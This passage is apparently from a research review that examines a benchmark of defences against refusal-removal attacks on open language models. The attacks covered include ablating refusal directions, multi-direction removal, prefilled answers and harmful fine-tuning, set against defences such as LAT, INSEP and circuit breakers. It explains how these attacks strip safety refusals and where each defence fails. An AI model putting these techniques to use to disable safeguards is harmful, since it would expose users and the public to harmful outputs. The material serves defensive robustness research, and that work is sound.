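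Four of the five attacks edit the weights. The first removes the difference in means, and the second, an affine version, also restores the average harmless component. The third removes several directions at once, and the fourth automatically searches over ways of removing directions. The fifth attack, prefilling, does not change the weights. Brugere and colleagues repeated each of the first three attacks with three samples of prompts, which gives nine measurements per defence and model. These repeats make it possible to distinguish chance variation in training from chance variation in estimating the vector.

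A classifier rates how harmful the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives a low score to a model that refuses everything, dodges every question or produces gibberish, so a broken model can look very safe. Brugere and colleagues therefore had a second language model judge whether answers were coherent, whether they addressed the request directly, and how often the model refused harmless prompts. They also measured MMLU, and combined everything into one score:

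composite = (1 − H) × min(C, D, 1 − R) × min(1, M/M₀)

H is the average harm over the five attacks, C and D are the shares of coherent and direct answers, and R is the share of harmless prompts refused. M is the model's MMLU score, and M₀ is the undefended model's score. Taking the minimum prevents a model from making up for gibberish by rarely refusing harmless prompts.

After latent adversarial training (LAT), Llama 3.2 1B had an average harm score of only 0.003, but it refused 86.8% of harmless prompts and its MMLU score fell from 46.7% to 30.9%. The composite score multiplies one minus average harm, the share of harmless prompts not refused, and the fraction of the MMLU score retained. For this model it is 0.997 × 0.132 × 0.66 = 0.087, far below the undefended model's 0.376.

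There is only one set of quality scores for each defence and model, rather than a separate set for each attack. If an attack reduces a model's output to nonsense, the harm score falls and nothing else in the composite reflects the loss of quality.

### LAT model by model

The first table gives the harm score of each undefended model, followed by that of its LAT version.

| Model | One direction removed | Affine version | Several directions removed | Automated search | Prefilled answer |
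|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.452 → 0.003 | 0.793 → 0.003 | 0.473 → 0.004 | 0.832 → 0.003 | 0.448 → 0.002 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.320 → 0.206 | 0.425 → 0.042 | 0.484 → 0.009 | 0.806 → 0.751 | 0.289 → 0.001 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.121 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.011 | 0.173 → 0.005 | 0.847 → 0.351 | 0.090 → 0.002 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.720 → 0.713 | 0.628 → 0.144 | 0.658 → 0.609 | 0.893 → 0.845 | 0.773 → 0.008 |
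| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.801 → 0.608 | 0.576 → 0.109 | 0.197 → 0.192 | 0.847 → 0.862 | 0.101 → 0.002 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.484 → 0.282 | 0.238 → 0.013 | 0.513 → 0.006 | 0.563 → 0.621 | 0.442 → 0.001 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.097 → 0.565 | 0.100 → 0.013 | 0.430 → 0.276 | 0.840 → 0.165 | 0.090 → 0.002 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.647 → 0.813 | 0.749 → 0.007 | 0.413 → 0.010 | 0.928 → 0.450 | 0.475 → 0.003 |

The second table shows what LAT did to ordinary behaviour. At least 97% of the undefended models' answers were coherent and direct.

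| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Coherent answers after LAT | Direct answers after LAT | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.0% → 86.8% | 65.8% | 26.9% | 46.7% → 30.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4.3% → 11.9% | 97.4% | 95.0% | 39.6% → 34.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.9% → 41.3% | 80.5% | 75.7% | 58.2% → 54.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.5% → 6.1% | 100% | 99.8% | 64.2% → 62.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.1% → 8.1% | 86.5% | 83.3% | 78.2% → 77.5% |
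| OLMo 2 13B | 4.6% → 11.6% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 66.5% → 65.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.3% → 16.2% | 98.8% | 96.8% | 81.0% → 80.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 5.3% → 10.0% | 80.4% | 80.7% | 79.8% → 75.3% |

LAT does not reliably protect models against removal of a single direction. The average harm score, excluding the broken Llama model, was 0.498 with LAT and 0.456 without it. With LAT, the score fell clearly in both OLMo models and in Qwen 2.5, hardly changed in Mistral, and rose in Gemma, Qwen 3 and Phi-4. These results agree with the two earlier tests on Llama 3 8B, in which Yu and colleagues found a small benefit from LAT and Xie and colleagues found almost none.

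Model family doesn't explain the pattern. Only OLMo and Qwen have two models each, and while both OLMo models improved, one Qwen model improved and the other got worse. Some of the variation is probably due to chance in training. The composite for LAT on Gemma has a standard error of 0.184 over three seeds, which is very large for a score between 0 and 1. Brugere and colleagues don't report the single-direction results for each seed, so it's hard to know which differences between models would appear again if the training were repeated.

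Averaged over all five attacks, LAT looks much better, with harm of 0.225 compared with 0.499 for the undefended models. Prefilling almost never worked on any LAT model. But the average composite score rose only from 0.469 to 0.517. It would have reached about 0.73 if the LAT models had kept the undefended models' quality scores. Poorer output therefore cancels roughly four fifths of the gain, or a little over half if the Llama model is excluded. These fractions depend on how the composite weights its components, and they are not the share of safe answers that were nonsense.

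Measuring only MMLU would have understated the damage from LAT. In Xie and colleagues' tests, LAT lowered Llama 3 8B's MMLU score by only 1.9 points but lowered its grade-school mathematics score from 75.4% to 60.4%. Ordinary refusal training lowered the mathematics score to 70.5%.

Phi-4 is the most interesting case for how models represent refusal. Removing the standard refusal vector barely affected the undefended model (harm of 0.097), but the automated search raised harm to 0.840, so refusal was easy to remove with a different edit. After LAT, removing the standard vector worked much better (0.565) and the search worked much worse (0.165). Gemma shows a weaker version of the same pattern.

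One explanation is that LAT made the difference in means a better estimate of the refusal direction, as it seems to have done in Llama 2. General weakening of the model's safety is less likely, since prefilling failed on the LAT version. But the attack's layer is also selected separately for each model, so the attack may have used a better layer after LAT. Swapping vectors between models would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Brugere and colleagues didn't do this.

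The affine attack almost always failed against LAT, possibly because refusal in these models depends on more than one component, as discussed earlier. The benchmark offers a simpler explanation, because resistance to this attack evidently doesn't require latent perturbations. While developing INSEP on Qwen 2.5 7B, Brugere and colleagues trained a version without its main objective, using only refusals, ordinary answers and refusals after a prefilled opening. Its harm score under the affine attack was 0.042, lower than LAT's 0.109. The attack may also have damaged some models' output, because it includes a term that pushes activations further from refusal than the harmless average.

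The LAT in this benchmark differs considerably from the version in the Llama 2 study. It is targeted, and it perturbs the embeddings and four later layers together, so the results can't separate the effects of embedding AT from those of LAT. The list of layers comes from the published code and suits models with about 32 layers. The two one-billion-parameter models have 16, and the paper doesn't explain how the list was adapted to them. A poor adaptation could be why LAT ruined Llama 3.2 1B, although the OLMo model of the same depth still worked fairly well after LAT.

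### The other defences and their tuning

The next table shows harm scores averaged over the eight models. The last two columns give the composite, first with harm averaged over the attacks and then with harm from only the most successful attack on each model.

| Method | One direction removed | Affine version | Several directions removed | Automated search | Prefilled answer | Composite, average | Composite, worst attack |
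|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.036 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.242 | 0.571 | 0.161 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.368 | 0.386 | 0.351 | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.436 | 0.043 | 0.139 | 0.506 | 0.003 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Undefended | 0.455 | 0.462 | 0.418 | 0.820 | 0.339 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.518 | 0.704 | 0.503 | 0.391 | 0.230 |

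LAT's score drops the most between the last two columns, because LAT blocks some attacks almost completely but leaves the model vulnerable to others. AMRA, which isn't in the table, scored 0.126 when one direction was removed, but often by badly damaging the model. On Gemma, only 17% of its answers were direct.

Brugere and colleagues rank their own method first, so it matters how well they trained its competitors. ReFAT's result is the most questionable. In Yu and colleagues' own tests, ReFAT greatly reduced harmful answers after ablation, but the ReFAT models that Brugere and colleagues retrained were more harmful than undefended ones. They were also more harmful under prefilling (0.503 compared with 0.339), an attack that removes no direction, which suggests that retraining caused a general loss of safety. ReFAT has no public code, so Brugere and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper, and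 they took its refusal examples from BeaverTails instead of the dataset that Yu and colleagues had used. When they added refusals after prefilled openings to ReFAT's training on Qwen 2.5 7B, harm under prefilling fell from 0.532 to 0.199. ReFAT seems to depend heavily on its training text, and its benchmark result may reflect this choice of text more than the effect of ablation during training.

ART's results depend on its learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Its developers chose a rate for training all of a model's weights, but Brugere and colleagues trained small adapters instead and found that this rate under-trains them. They picked higher rates for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B but kept the original rate for the other six models. Harm after removal of one direction fell from 0.452 to 0.027 in the Llama model and from 0.801 to 0.160 in the Qwen model, but it rose in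 five of the other six. ART's average is therefore a poor measure of what the method can do. Even its success on the Llama model was partly due to evasion, since only 67% of that model's answers were direct.

Brugere and colleagues used LAT's published code but set the batch size and number of training steps themselves. They left LAT out of their search for better settings because they had problems training it. They ran that search for five of the methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, with 100 trials each. The best composite score among the top trials rose from 0.459 to 0.763 for representation rerouting and from 0.607 to 0.730 for ART. Default settings therefore understate the competitors' performance, but none of them reached INSEP's default score of 0.864 on that model even after tuning.

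INSEP also had advantages in this comparison. Brugere and colleagues chose its training data by testing combinations against their attacks on Llama 3.2 1B, and they trained it partly against prefilling. With prefilling removed from the composite, INSEP still ranks first on average, although ART does slightly better on Mistral. INSEP's lead over these particular versions of the other methods seems to be real, but we can't infer from its size how much better the underlying idea is.

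### Making harmful and harmless activations overlap

INSEP trains a model to reduce the separability of harmful and harmless activations along the difference in means. Let p be an activation's component along the refusal vector. For a set U of harmful prompts and a set S of harmless ones, the separability index at a layer is

d = (mean of p over U − mean of p over S)² / (variance of p over U + variance of p over S)

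In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average components were 7 and 2. If the variance is 1 in each group, d is (7 − 2)²/2 = 12.5. Halving every activation would quarter both the squared gap between the averages and the variances, so shrinking all the activations by the same factor doesn't lower d.

At each training step, INSEP selects the harmful and harmless prompts that are easiest to tell apart, recomputes the refusal vector from them, and updates the weights to reduce d. Other loss terms train the model to reproduce its own earlier refusals and its answers to harmless prompts. Without those terms, the easiest way to make the two groups overlap would be to stop distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, which would also remove refusal.

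Training can lower d by bringing the averages together or by spreading each group out. In Llama 3.2 1B, it nearly closed the gap between the averages at layer 8 and raised the standard deviation within groups from 0.39 to 1.33. Refusal vectors computed from separate samples of prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.99 before training and about 0.8 on average afterwards.

Overlap accounts for only part of the protection. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing one direction gave a harm score of 0.801 without any defence, 0.430 after training on the behavioural terms alone (ordinary supervised training on refusals and answers), and 0.052 after full training. The behavioural terms therefore account for about half the improvement. The benchmark doesn't include a comparable control for LAT.

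The difference between two groups can become more concentrated while the groups become less separable. INSEP and LAT are therefore not necessarily opposites, even though INSEP makes the groups overlap and LAT reportedly concentrates their difference in two directions. Suppose the difference in means has a squared length of 100 and the total variance within each group is 50. If each group has a variance of only 0.5 along the refusal vector, d is 100 and that direction explains 50.5% of the squared length of the paired differences. If the variance along the vector grows to 10 in each group and the total stays the same, the direction explains 60%, but d falls to 5.

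Something like this could explain why the LAT model's harmful and harmless prompts overlapped more in Abbas and colleagues' plots even though its leading component accounted for a larger share of the variance. The published shares don't show whether it does, because they don't separate the gap between the two groups from the spread within them.

INSEP has only been tested against attackers who estimate their vectors in fairly simple ways. Most of the attacks computed their vectors from prompts much like those in INSEP's training data. In Llama 3.2 1B, INSEP still reduced harm when the vector was estimated from an unrelated set of prompts, with a score of 0.033 compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test an attacker who uses gradient descent to search the defended model for a new direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues do.

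### Representation rerouting and several directions

Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, doesn't try to strengthen refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed it to interrupt a model that has already begun to answer harmfully. Let h₀ be the original model's activation on harmful text and h the trained model's activation on the same text. Let g₀ and g be the corresponding activations on text that should be unaffected. The loss is

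L = a · max(0, cos(h, h₀)) + b · ‖g − g₀‖₂

The first term is zero once h is at right angles to h₀. For example, an original activation of (3, 4) could move to (−4, 3), where later layers can no longer use it in the usual way. The second term keeps all other activations unchanged, and its weight b grows during training as a shrinks. To get past the model's existing refusals, Zou and colleagues often trained on harmful answers with the requests deleted.

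Circuit-breaker training aims to turn harmful answers into nonsense or a refusal. A failed ablation attack on a model trained this way is weak evidence about its refusal direction, because the attack may have suppressed refusal completely before the answer turned into nonsense a few words later. As a side effect of the training, the lengths of the activation vectors often rise sharply when the circuit breaker takes effect.

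In Zou and colleagues' own tests on Llama 3 8B, rerouting cut the success rate of prefilling from 84.9% to 3.3% and the success rate of an attack on the hidden states from 91.2% to 8.7%. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) then made a few simple changes to an attack on the input embeddings and reached 100% success against the same defence. That attack had no limit on the size of its perturbations, so its success is little evidence about ordinary jailbreaks, but it showed that the original test had been too weak.

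Results under ablation have depended just as much on the test. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the rerouted Llama 3 8B withstood removal of its own vector but not the original model's, while the rerouted Llama 2 7B did the reverse. In the benchmark, rerouting with default settings left four of the eight models almost exactly as harmful as before under most attacks, which suggests it had barely changed them. Rerouting looked strongest on Mistral, which scored 0.010 after removal of one direction, but only 62% of that model's answers were coherent.

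*SOM Directions Are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2026) tested a released Mistral 7B model with rerouting on 159 harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to none of them without an attack, to 5.0% after removal of one direction, and to 25.8% after removal of several related directions together. The researchers took these directions from different regions of the harmful activations, measured each from the harmless average, and searched for a combination that worked well. The 25.8% is the best result of several combinations on the test requests, so it slightly overstates the attack's success. Rerouting still blocked about three quarters of the requests, but testing only one direction would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of five or more.

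The same study found a much larger gap in the undefended Llama 2 7B, the baseline model of the LAT study. With its default system prompt, removing one direction produced no harmful answers, while removing several produced them 59.1% of the time. (Arditi and colleagues had reported 22.6% for one direction with that prompt, but Piras and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result.) Many of the directions were moderately or strongly aligned with one another and with the difference in means. The model therefore appeared to resist the removal of one direction without any adversarial training, and this resistance disappeared when the attack covered more of the same region.

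LAT scored much lower in the benchmark when several directions were removed (0.139) than when one was (0.436). This is odd, because removing more of the refusal signal should make refusal less likely. One tuned version of representation rerouting shows the same pattern, scoring 0.824 for one direction and 0.031 for several. The larger edit may have damaged the models' output. Brugere and colleagues also describe removing a whole set of directions without searching for the best combination, so their version of the attack may be weaker than the original. LAT's low score therefore doesn't show that it would withstand this attack.

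A model can also resist removal of a refusal direction on some kinds of request and not others. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, removing a direction computed from safety refusals brought refusal close to zero on two sets of harmful requests in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, but the models still refused 30% to 50% of requests in several other categories. None of the benchmark's defences protects against an attacker who retrains the model. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama 3.2 1B, every defended model scored within 0.07 of the undefended one. Calling a model "resistant" is therefore informative only if readers also know the attack, how the vector was estimated, and which requests were tested.

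### From harm scores to geometry

As with ReFAT and DeepRefusal, a low harm score after ablation doesn't identify what carries refusal. The score may be low because ablation damaged the model so much that it can't give a useful answer to anything. A high score means the attack removed enough of the refusal signal, but not that the signal lay in one direction. A signal spread over ten directions could also fail after losing one if later layers need all ten.

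Brugere and colleagues measured internal geometry in detail only for INSEP and the undefended model, and mostly at one layer of Llama 3.2 1B. They report no stable rank, explained variance or separability index for the LAT models, and they haven't released the trained weights. Their benchmark therefore can't confirm or refute the claim that LAT concentrates refusal in two directions.

If that concentration also held for the directions that control refusal, LAT models should stop refusing after fewer directions are removed than undefended models do. Piras and colleagues' method could test this on the Llama 2 models, where the undefended version refused less and less as more directions were removed. Phi-4 would be the best model for testing whether LAT improves the refusal vector. If LAT produced a better estimate of a direction that both versions use, removing the LAT version's vector from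 the undefended Phi-4 should raise harm well above 0.097. If harm stayed near 0.097, LAT more likely changed how Phi-4 itself depends on that direction.
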